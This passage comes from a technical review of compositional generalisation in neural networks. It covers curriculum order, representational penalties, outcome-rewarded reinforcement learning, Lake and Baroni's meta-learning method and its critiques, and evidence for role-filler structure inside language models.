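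Ito and colleagues trained a small network on single rules, on pairs of rules, or on both, and then tested it on three-rule tasks without further training. A network with no earlier training scored 23%, about chance (25%). Training on single rules alone raised this to only 32%. Training on pairs did more than training on single rules to produce parallel representations, in which changing one rule shifts the network's internal activity in the same direction whatever the other rules are. During training on both, accuracy on the three-rule tasks rose closely in step with how parallel the representations were. Del Río and colleagues found a similar relation in their networks (correlation 0.73).

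This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the pretrained networks learned from tasks that the others never received.

### Blocked and interleaved practice

Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, trained people on the same examples in different orders. Participants learned where to move a pirate on a screen in response to a coloured shape. In the grid version, colour determined one coordinate and shape the other. In the polar version, one feature set the distance from the centre and the other the angle. Participants practised 9 of the 25 coloured shapes and were tested on the remaining 16.

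The 9 items were every shape in one colour and every colour of one shape. In blocked practice, participants went through one of these sets and then the other. In interleaved practice, the items came in random order. The table shows how many people and how many standard networks gave answers to the new items that fitted the rule better than random guessing would.

| Version and order | People | Standard networks |
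|---|---|---|
| Grid, blocked | 47 of 58 | 1 of 58 |
| Grid, interleaved | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Polar, blocked | 57 of 62 | 13 of 62 |
| Polar, interleaved | 48 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Blocked training helped people, though on this measure the difference in the polar version was marginal (p = 0.06). Training order made no difference for the networks.

The choice of practice items did affect the networks, but in the opposite direction to people. When the items came from the two diagonals of the grid instead of one row and one column, the share of people who generalised fell from about three quarters to one third, while the number of networks that generalised rose from 0 of 63 to 24 of 61. This may be because most colours occur with two shapes on the diagonals but with only one in the row-and-column design. If so, the networks benefited from variety, and people from being able to study one feature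 at a time.

Dekker and colleagues made networks behave more like people by adding a second set of connections, which learn which input and output changes tend to happen together. During a block in which only the shape varies, only one coordinate of the target moves, so these connections link shape to that coordinate and then switch off the ordinary connections that do not fit the link. With this addition, networks generalised on average after blocked practice but not after interleaved practice.

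*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) traced the difference to two ways a single transformer can learn. In-weight learning is ordinary training, which changes the connection weights. In-context learning uses examples supplied in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. On a version of the pirate task, a network that learned only through its weights did better with interleaved than with blocked practice, because each new block overwrote what it had learned from the last one. It learned the practised items but did poorly on new combinations, whichever order was used.

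After training on many small tasks of the same kind, a form of meta-learning, the network could work out the rule from nine examples in its input. It answered new combinations correctly and did better when the examples came in blocks. When the grid was rotated so that each coordinate depended on both features, in-context learning failed. The resulting errors caused larger weight changes, and interleaving again worked better.

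The advantage of blocked examples came from the meta-training, which used blocked tasks. But two large language models that had not been trained on such tasks, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also generalised well from nine examples and did better when these came in blocks. Russin, Pavlick and Frank suspect that this comes from training on ordinary text, since people tend to write about related things together.

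Other evidence also suggests that no order is best for every learner. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports that people learned the hidden patterns of stories better in blocks, while models with a single shared store of knowledge suffered interference from blocked practice. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* describes a network that also learns such patterns better in blocks, but the order that suits it depends on a setting for how long one situation is expected to last. *The curriculum effect in visual learning* reports no significant difference between a shuffled order and one that went from easy to hard.

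### Penalising inconsistent representations

Training can also reward something other than the next correct symbol. Gordon and colleagues' equivariant network satisfies an exact algebraic constraint whatever its weights. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a softer constraint that any network can learn. It rests on the idea of a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves an operation. If a network represents "twice" as a single operation, the same transformation should turn its vector for "jump" into its vector for "jump twice", and its vector for "walk" into its vector for "walk twice". The homomorphism error measures how far this fails:

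HE = average of d(Φ(m(e)), ⋆ₘ(Φ(e)))

Here e is an expression such as "jump", m is a modifier such as "twice", and Φ gives the network's internal vector for an expression. ⋆ₘ is a transformation learned for m, and d is the squared distance between the two vectors. An and Du fit three kinds of transformation, from a simple linear map to a small neural network, and average their errors.

One study trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, inserting up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. It then tested them on longer commands without these words. As the number of meaningless words rose, the error rose and accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Making the network deeper had little effect on error or accuracy.

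An and Du then added the error to the training objective, as a penalty on two of the four layers. Accuracy on the longer commands improved (p = 0.023), but it is unclear whether the penalty worked for the intended reason. In this version, the transformation receives the vectors for both "jump" and "twice", and its target is the average of the two, so a transformation that learned to average would bring the penalty close to zero whatever the network's representations were. The improvement might come from a more general effect, such as smaller internal vectors, which would also reduce squared distances. That could explain why the error for commands joined by "then" also fell, although the penalty did not target it.

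### Rewarding the whole answer

Ordinary training scores each output symbol separately, but an answer with one wrong symbol is still wrong. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether rewarding complete answers works better. They used two pretrained language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Each first received ordinary supervised training on the benchmark, because reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable. Reinforcement learning then continued as follows:

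1. The model generates 8 answers to the same input.
2. Each answer receives a reward r.
3. The method computes each answer's advantage, (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 8 rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

The simpler reward is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for any other. If 2 of the 8 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A composite reward gives partial credit, with one part for using the right symbols and another for the right arrangement. If the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN and the model produces JUMP LTURN LTURN, the output gets full marks for the symbols and two thirds for the arrangement. The table gives exact-match accuracy averaged over three runs.

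| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, simple reward | Llama, composite reward | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, simple reward | Qwen, composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 73.7% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
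| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but mostly by one to four points. The composite reward was not consistently better than the simple one. The largest gains were on SCAN's length split, mostly on outputs of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22. Even with these gains, accuracy on that split was about the same as the 20% median that Csordás and colleagues' small transformer reached with shared layers and relative positions.

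Fu and Liu also let the Llama model try each SCAN length problem 10 times. At least one answer was correct on 23.8% of the problems after supervised training, and on 23.8% or 24.4% after reinforcement learning. With a single attempt, the model solved 11.0% after supervised training, and 18.6% or 23.9% after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose correct answers it could already produce, but hardly increased the number of problems it could solve.

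The simple reward explains this limit. If all 8 answers are wrong, they all receive 0, so training cannot favour one over another. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes the same difficulty for long reasoning problems. If a model solves a short block of steps 10% of the time, it would solve a problem made of 10 such blocks about once in 10 billion attempts, which makes training directly at full length impractical. The paper examines whether a learner can instead use the way the blocks combine to progress from short problems to long ones without an exponential increase in the amount of training.

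## Meta-learning over many small grammars

Almost all the training methods described so far keep the task fixed. In SCAN, "jump" always means JUMP, so a network can store that pairing in its weights. Meta-learning changes the task throughout training. Each small task, called an episode, has its own hidden rules, a few study examples that follow them, and queries for the network to answer. Because the same word means something else in the next episode, the network must infer meanings and rules from the study examples instead of relying on meanings stored in its weights.

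Lake and Baroni (2023) used this idea to train a standard transformer to recombine words and rules, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they present the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks lack systematicity.

### One episode

The main task uses invented words and coloured circles. The hidden grammar of an episode has four primitives, which are words that stand for a colour, and three functions, which are words that rearrange or repeat their neighbours. In one version of the grammar:

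- "dax" means red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow.
- "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" gives RED RED RED.
- "blicket" puts the word before it on both sides of the word after it, so "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" gives BLUE RED.

Instead of this list, the learner receives 14 study examples, each an instruction with its output: the four primitives on their own, two examples of each function, and four that combine functions. The word "zup" occurs only on its own, so it has the same role as "jump" in SCAN. To answer the query "zup fep", the learner has to get the meaning of "zup" from its single example, infer from other examples that "fep" means three repetitions, and combine the two into YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. A harder query such as "zup blicket lug kiki dax fep" also requires knowing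 the order in which the functions apply. The study examples show that "kiki" applies to the results of the other functions, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.

### Practice on 100,000 grammars

Lake and Baroni's transformer has about 1.4 million parameters, with three encoder layers and three decoder layers. The encoder receives the query and all the study examples as one string, and the decoder produces the colours. Training made 50 passes through 100,000 episodes, each with a randomly generated grammar. A grammar pairs words with colours at random and defines three functions. A function word either follows its one argument or stands between two. An argument can be a word or a phrase, and the output lists the arguments in some order with repetitions. For example, one function turns "x lug y" into y x y x x. The training set excluded the final test grammar and versions of it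 with different words and colours.

At test time the weights stay frozen, so the network relies on the in-context learning that Russin, Pavlick and Frank studied with the pirate task.

Training also included an easier auxiliary task, in which the network received each study example again as a query and had to find the matching example in its input and copy the output. In a later replication, a transformer trained without this copy task scored 69% on new queries, compared with 95% for the full method, and could reproduce only 72% of the study examples in its own input. Lake and Baroni also trained a network only to copy, and it predicted people's answers to new queries far worse than the network trained with the full method.

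### People and the network on the same test

Lake and Baroni gave the test to 25 people, who studied the 14 examples in stages and then answered 10 queries with the examples still on the screen. Their answers matched the grammar exactly in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of cases where the output was longer than any they had studied. In 24.4% of the mistakes, people translated each word into one circle, as if "fep" were also a colour. They also often kept the outputs of "kiki" in the order of the words instead of swapping them.

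An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 examples scored 0% in all ten runs. The most systematic of ten MLC runs answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers from its output probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human 80.7%. On longer outputs, the sampled answers were right 77.8% of the time.

The network resembles people partly because of how it was trained. In 20% of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct target with an imitation of a human mistake, such as a word-for-word translation or a function with its two arguments swapped. They chose that share to match the human error rate. The best run's perfect score therefore tells us more than the similarity does, because the network had to learn the correct rule from targets that were wrong a fifth of the time.

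They also measured how well each model predicted people's individual answers, using the log-likelihood, which is higher (closer to zero) when the model gives more probability to the answers people chose. MLC scored −358.1, and a symbolic model given the correct grammar and the same artificial mistakes scored −357.2, so this experiment does not favour the network over a symbolic account. In a second experiment, which does favour the network, 29 other people guessed the outputs of unknown instructions without study examples. MLC, trained on some participants' guesses, predicted those of the others better than the symbolic model did (−693.1 against −1,008.5).

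In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) describe the earlier reliance on hand-designed mistakes as a weakness. Their newer method trains a larger transformer on synthetic episodes, then fine-tunes it on human answers. On the instruction task, the log-likelihood of held-out answers rose from −466.4 after the first stage to −343.6 after the second. A network trained only on the human answers scored −1,653.6, so the method's performance still depends mostly on the synthetic training.

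### SCAN and COGS with changing word meanings

To apply MLC to existing benchmarks, Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling the vocabulary of the training set. In SCAN, they randomly reassigned the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" in most episodes, so that "jump" might mean LOOK in one episode and RUN in another. Words such as "twice" kept their meanings, which the network could store in its weights. Each episode had 10 study examples. At test time every word had its original meaning, and "jump" on its own was one of the study examples. In COGS, they shuffled the nouns, proper names and some classes of verbs in the same way. The table gives error rates averaged over five runs, with the same transformer architecture in both columns.

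| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, "jump" in longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, sentences like those in training | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The gain on SCAN is very large, and no earlier method in this report did as well on all three hard splits. On COGS, Lake and Baroni trained the ordinary transformer long enough that it already got about 94% of the lexical cases right, which left far fewer errors for meta-learning to correct.

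Like Gordon and colleagues' equivariant network, the method requires a designer to know which words are interchangeable. It needs less information than that network did on the "jump" split, because the designer doesn't have to specify which word goes with which action.

MLC's error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS. Reshuffling meanings gives the network practice with new content in familiar arrangements, but not with longer commands or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni point out that their network did handle longer outputs on the invented grammars, where the structures also varied between episodes, and suggest that better-chosen episodes could help with length too.

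### Three levels of evidence

High accuracy on new episodes could mean that a network infers rules, or that it fills new words into patterns it has practised. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence that bear on the choice:

- **Benchmark evidence** is accuracy on held-out episodes from the same generator as the training episodes.
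- **Behavioural evidence** comes from varying one property at a time, such as the length of a query or the form of a rule, and checking whether the network still applies the rules in its study examples.
- **Grammar-level evidence** would require recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal activity and showing that this grammar accounts for its answers.

They tested the first two levels on their own replication of Lake and Baroni's transformer, on an LSTM with an added memory, and on the networks Lake and Baroni released.

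On the benchmark level, the transformer correctly answered 95.2% of the queries in 200 held-out episodes, and the LSTM 87.8%. But these episodes contain little that is structurally new. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 use a set of three functions that also occurs in training, ignoring which words and colours are involved. Willkomm and colleagues, counting slightly more strictly, found 178, plus 21 that recombine familiar functions and only one that contains a new function. The queries are also mostly simple; in training, 76.5% use at most one function. On held-out queries whose outermost function joins two whole phrases, the transformer's accuracy fell to 74.0% and the LSTM's to 48.9%.

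Averages also hide large differences between episodes. Woydt and colleagues found one episode in which Lake and Baroni's network answered only 41% of the queries correctly. In that episode, one function doubles its argument and another triples it. The only study example with the doubling word also contains the tripling word, and the network tended to treat both as "three times". The answer to that example has six circles, so a systematic learner could work out what the doubling word means.

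### Small changes to the test

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had found most accurate, which was trained without artificial mistakes. They kept the study examples from the human test, generated 100 new query strings, and tried each string under every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 strings, under only some for 24, and under none for 25.

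With the words used above, the network handled "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but was unreliable on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs only in the first word. Its accuracy on the second pattern averaged about 46%, ranging from 16% when the withheld word meant yellow to 62% when it meant green. Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised the average to about 64%, but accuracy still varied widely with the colour, which a rule should ignore.

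Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "fep" with functions that repeat a word some other number of times. The training generator only produces functions that output two to eight items. The network could not learn to repeat a word once or nine times, and could not even copy the outputs of such examples when they were in its input. Accuracy also fell gradually from two repetitions to eight, as longer functions were rarer in training. When they trained a new network without any functions of length four, it was unreliable on four repetitions, although its training included three and five.

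A comparison by Willkomm and colleagues suggests that the transformer handles new combinations of familiar properties well, but does much less well when a function has a property it never saw vary in training. They took functions with two single-word arguments and gave them seven-item output patterns that training had paired only with other kinds of function. The transformer scored 95% on these new pairings and 96% on familiar ones. It could solve the new ones by copying the pattern from a study example and replacing the two colours. They then changed one property that the generator keeps fixed, such as the position of the function word or the number of arguments, while showing the new function in the study examples just as often. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%. For some of these functions the transformer also failed to reproduce the study examples, so the failure is not only one of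 generalisation, but accuracy was also low where it reproduced them well.

A similar limit applies to primitives, which stood for exactly one colour throughout training. Willkomm and colleagues built episodes whose examples together implied that "dax" means BLUE YELLOW, without showing "dax" alone. Both networks could reproduce all the examples but still answered "dax" with a single colour.

Both models were less accurate on longer queries, even at lengths seen in training. On new queries of two words, the transformer scored 98.4% and the LSTM 98.5%. On new queries of eight words, the transformer's accuracy was down to 64.5% and the LSTM's to 10.5%. At nine words, one more than any query in training, the transformer scored 16.3%. Its outputs almost always stopped after eight colours, the longest output in training, regardless of the correct answer.

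Extra study examples could also hurt performance. A transformer trained with 15 per episode scored 88% when given 25 at test time, but only 41% when given 40. Additional examples provide more information about the rules, but they also make the input longer than any the network was trained on.

### Correct on the parts, wrong on the whole

The most serious failure involves only familiar elements. Willkomm and colleagues gave the network two functions of a kind common in training. The function f swaps the phrases on either side of it, and g joins them in their original order. The study examples showed both functions, included queries that used them together, and made clear which one applies first.

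Take the query "a f b g c f d", and write A for the colour of "a", and so on. When f takes the larger phrases, the correct answer is D B C A, which one can reach in two parts:

1. The inner expression "a f b g c" gives B C A, because g joins b and c, and f then moves a to the end.
2. The outer step puts d in front of that result. Written as a separate query, with the inner result already filled in, it is "b c a f d".

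The transformer answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases but got none of the full queries right. Most of its answers (80.5%) matched D C B A, the answer to "a f b f c f d", as if the middle function were also f. In the mirror-image case, with two uses of g around one of f, it answered both parts correctly in every case but the full query in 2.6%. It could handle the length, since it scored 100% on queries of the same length that used f three times.

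The version that Lake and Baroni trained without artificial mistakes failed in the same way, so imitating human errors did not cause the failure. The LSTM answered both parts correctly in only 6.9% and 17.1% of cases, so for that network the test is weak evidence about composition itself.

These results fit Chang and colleagues' idea of coverage. Putting new colours into a demonstrated pattern only swaps one interchangeable fragment for another. But if no study example shows a chain of three functions, the chain has to be derived from smaller steps.

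### Inside a small network

Grammar-level evidence requires examining the network's internals. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) did this for a smaller transformer, with two encoder and two decoder layers, trained on 10,000 episodes similar to those of MLC. It scored 98% on held-out episodes. They disabled individual attention heads to find which ones its answers depended on.

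Suppose the question is "B S A", and the study examples say that A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "A S D" gives pink red. The function S therefore swaps its arguments. The network answers roughly as follows:

1. It labels each colour in the study examples with the position of its word in the question. Red gets "third", because A is the third symbol in "B S A", and blue gets "first".
2. It labels each colour in the output of "A S D" with the position of its word within that example. Pink gets "third", because D is the third symbol, and red gets "first".
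3. The decoder goes through that output from left to right. Pink carries the label "third", so the decoder looks for the colour labelled "third" in the question, which is red. Red in the example carries the label "first", so the next colour is blue.

The answer is red blue. The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers, so a transformer with no built-in binding mechanism had learned something close to one. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B inside the network, the main output head attended to blue instead of red, as this account predicts. They could not control the complete answer, because several heads do similar jobs.

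This procedure works for any colours, which explains why new words are easy. But it takes the arrangement from a single study example and does not apply one function to the result of another. Willkomm and colleagues therefore regard it as a circuit for one function application, not a recovered grammar. Nobody has yet traced how the larger MLC network handles nested functions, or why it loses track of the middle one.

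### What the original claim covered

Lake and Baroni had anticipated some of these failures. They wrote that MLC does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised, and that it cannot produce symbols outside its vocabulary. It works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the queries differ from the study examples within the episode. This claim does not cover functions that repeat a word nine times or come before their arguments. The failures on longer outputs match those they had reported for SCAN.

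This explains the chain less well, because its length, functions and study examples all lie within the range of training. Queries with three functions are rare in training and so may be unfamiliar, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the network answered the chain with three uses of f perfectly. Goodale and Mascarenhas's unreliable strings also came from the original test grammar.

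A second reply is that neither group of critics gave its new items to human participants. Lake and Baroni claimed that the network generalises as people do, and people made mistakes on about a fifth of the queries in their study. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on the new items, and expect that someone who had seen words repeated three and five times would have no difficulty with four. That seems likely for simple repetition, but it is less obvious for a chain of swaps and joins with seven words. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network makes mistakes where people do.

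The re-tests therefore weaken the claim that MLC teaches a network to apply rules more than the claim that MLC resembles human performance on the original items. They do not address Goodale and Mascarenhas's objection that even perfect behaviour would not explain why minds are systematic.

### Incentives and practice

Lake has since presented MLC as one case of a general approach. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that researchers have underestimated neural networks because ordinary training neither rewards the abilities they care about nor gives the networks a chance to practise them. In their formulation, each episode consists of demonstrations S, queries X and target answers Y, and training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

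p_θ(Y | S, X)

the probability of the targets given the demonstrations and queries. The designer's job is to build episodes in which only the desired skill leads to a high score.

They apply this to four long-standing weaknesses of neural networks: systematic generalisation, learning from a few examples, reasoning in several steps, and catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of an old skill while learning a new one. Forgetting is the clearest example. If a network learns to classify animals and then written characters, its objective during the second task covers only characters and does not penalise forgetting the animals. In the meta-learning version, an episode presents both tasks in turn and then tests the network on both, so the objective penalises forgetting directly. A network trained this way succeeded on Split-MNIST, a standard test of forgetting on which hand-designed methods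 had failed.

Irie and Lake state the same main limitation as the original MLC paper. The method relies on networks generalising within the range of their training, so practice on one family of problems will probably not carry over to very different ones. Someone also has to design the episode generator. Ordinary text may supply some practice without a designer, for example when a passage introduces a new concept and then uses it in several combinations.

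Lake and Baroni compare this kind of practice with child development, because children get better at learning words as they grow and seem to learn, between infancy and pre-school, to combine functions. They do not claim that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars. Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on episodes that resemble a child's experience in both content and amount.

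Willkomm and colleagues treat the failed chain as a test of the programme. Adding such chains to the training episodes would probably teach the network those chains, but it is an open question whether broader practice would also prevent failures on chains left out of training.

### Grids instead of words

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, tested whether the method works outside language. Their puzzles take their form from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each grid here is 10 × 10 and contains one or two objects. The hidden grammar links three features of an object to three transformations. For example:

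- its shape: L-shaped objects move down by one cell;
- its colour: green objects flip horizontally;
- its neighbour: objects that share the grid with a certain grey object grow into the row above.

A green L-shaped object therefore moves down and flips. Each episode has 12 study examples, six that show one transformation and six that show two at once. The query requires all three transformations together. Training and test queries combine different sets of transformations. For example, the network might train on queries that combine moving, rotating and reflecting, then be tested on queries that combine moving, rotating and extending.

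A transformer with 5.7 million parameters, trained in the MLC style with the copy task, solved 78.3% of the test queries on the main split and averaged 86.7% over four different splits. It reached 88.1% on a version with more directions and colours. When the study examples showed the same three-way combination as the query, accuracy was 98.8%.

General-purpose language models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, scored below 3% on the main split. The small network had trained on about 83,000 episodes of this kind of puzzle and the language models had not practised it, so the gap in scores mostly reflects practice. The 8-billion-parameter model that won the 2024 ARC Prize gives a fairer comparison. It scored 0.7% as supplied and 78.2% after further training on the study examples from the test episodes.

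Mondorf and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exact-match accuracy across the four splits.

| Version | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 6.0 |
| No copy task | 69.1% | 9.2 |
| No study examples with a single transformation | 75.3% | 13.0 |
| No study examples with two transformations | 21.0% | 19.1 |

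The last row matters most for the question of rules. A learner that had a separate rule for each feature and could apply any three in succession would need little beyond the single examples, but the network depended much more on seeing the transformations already combined in pairs. Willkomm and colleagues read this as further evidence that such networks extend demonstrated combinations instead of composing rules from scratch. The pairs may also carry information that the single examples lack, because the result of some transformations depends on their order. An object that grows to the left and then rotates ends up with a different shape from one that rotates first. Some of the drop could therefore come from missing information about order, which the ablation does not separate from a failure to compose.

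## Rule-like structure that standard networks learn unaided

The transformer that Tang and colleagues examined had learned to treat positions as roles and colours as fillers, but only after training on thousands of small grammars. Most networks are not trained this way and have no separate streams, slots or tensor products. If they develop a similar division on their own, built-in separation may be unnecessary, or may only save training data. Some researchers look for role-filler structure inside ordinary trained networks. Others increase the size and variety of the training set and measure accuracy on new combinations.

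### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained recurrent networks to read up to six digits and reproduce them. The encoder turned the digits into a single vector, and the decoder received nothing else. To find out how this vector recorded the order of the digits, they worked in three steps:

1. They guessed what the roles might be. In the sequence 5 2 4, the 5 could fill the role "first from the left" or "third from the right". Under another scheme, every digit has the same role, so the vector records which digits occur but not their order.
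2. They learned a vector for each digit and each role, along with one linear transformation, so that Smolensky's formula came as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
3. They removed the encoder, gave the decoder the vectors from the formula, and counted how often it still produced the right digits. Neither part received further training.

The last step gives the substitution accuracy. For a network that read from left to right, it was over 99% when each role combined a digit's positions from both ends, 87% with positions from the left alone and 11% with positions from the right alone. A network that processed the digits along a tree fitted only the roles based on tree positions. A network that read in both directions fitted none of the six schemes, though it also reproduced only 83% of the sequences itself. Since the method does not fit every network, a good fit is some evidence that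 a network has the structure described.

McCoy and colleagues found much less structure in four networks that encoded English sentences. They trained classifiers on these encodings and checked how often the classifiers made the same decisions when given the formula's vectors instead. On three of the four tasks, the scheme with a single role did about as well as the others, so the encodings were close to an unordered collection of words. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another. For one encoder, roles based on grammatical trees preserved 76% of the decisions on that task, compared with 58% for the single role.

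### DISCOVER on language models

McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky extended this method to much larger networks, under the name DISCOVER, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They began with small networks of four types, each trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Roles that combined a letter's positions from both ends of the list gave an average substitution accuracy of at least 97.3% for every network type and task. A scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours did worse despite having 729 roles, compared with 21, so the number of adjustable vectors doesn't explain the result. When they trained networks to sort lists alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, the single-role scheme fitted well.

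Because a language model has a vector for each word rather than one for the sentence, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence can accumulate. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS-20b, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula with the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstructions.

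On more complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the formula than with the real vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the sentences from the formula and 71% from the model's own vectors, although it had been trained only on the model's vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues conclude that these vectors are a noisy version of an exact role-filler structure. Zhang and McCoy found that, on sentences with a fixed subject-verb-object form, the formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent whole sentences, but only more than 60% for language models.

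A trained decoder can show that a language model's vectors contain information, but not that the model uses it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, running short Python functions, and three grammatical changes such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with the formula's vectors and let the model finish its answer. Without the replacement, GPT-OSS scored 76% on the syllogisms, 94% on the passives and over 96% on the rest. The replacement lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. The best scheme assumed that each word's vector holds a role-filler pair for every word so far, with roles specific to the task.

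Researchers could also edit one filler-role pair without changing the others. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the pair for 3 and adding one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Edits such as moving "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" worked in 98% of cases. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Changing only the vector of the edited word was almost enough to replace a filler but worked much less well for changing a role, so information about structure seems to be spread across the vectors of many words.

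### Pairs withheld from the fit

These results leave open whether a network binds roles and fillers by a general method. It could store "clever in the subject" and "clever in the object" as two unrelated patterns, and DISCOVER could learn both. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain role-filler pairs. For example, they removed every list with C in third place, then tested the formula on lists that had it there.

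They compared the results with the best score possible if the network stored unrelated patterns. If a list of six letters contains three withheld pairs, such a network could at best place the other three letters correctly, leaving three letters for three empty positions. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

Every network beat this baseline except the standard transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic, one of its six tasks. All seven language models beat it at the full stop. Most of these networks therefore have a common way of combining fillers with roles.

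This is weaker evidence of systematic generalisation than it may appear, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the fit, and the networks' own training data included them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, an early method that learns one vector per word. Its vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". But if "queen" never occurred in training, its vector would be arbitrary, however orderly the others were. Similarly, a network could represent every familiar pair in an orderly way and still fail on "hedgehog" as an object, as Kim and Linzen's networks often did.

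### Three kinds of attention head

DISCOVER describes the form of a network's vectors but not the computation that produces them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced a computation in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of random tokens, and an unfinished third, which it completed correctly 95% of the time.

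Suppose the examples are "cup pen cup" and "sky red sky", followed by "oak fig". The model reaches "oak" in three stages:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. The second "cup" attends to the first, and the head passes on mainly the position of the match, with little about the word. The last item thus receives a label that amounts to "same as the first", or A.
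2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example. Both carry the label A, so these heads predict that an A comes next.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the item that has the role A in the unfinished example, which is "oak", and copy it.

The first stage does roughly what the Abstractor does by design. Ordinary training on text had produced it without a designer.

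To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles, such as "cup pen cup" and "pen cup cup". They copied one head's activity from one prompt into the other. If the head carries the role, the model should switch towards the other rule's answer. They also disabled heads, starting with those that had the largest effect, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least influential heads in the same layers reduced it to zero only when almost all of them were off. Each experiment used only 20 prompts, and the task involves just two simple rules.

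The vectors from the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they still contained some information about the particular words.

### Variety in the training data

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, with one example per prompt, and varied the training data. To test whether a network used an abstract role, they averaged its activity at the last item separately for ABA and ABB examples. They then added the difference between the two averages to its activity on a new prompt, without changing any words. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the other rule's answer.

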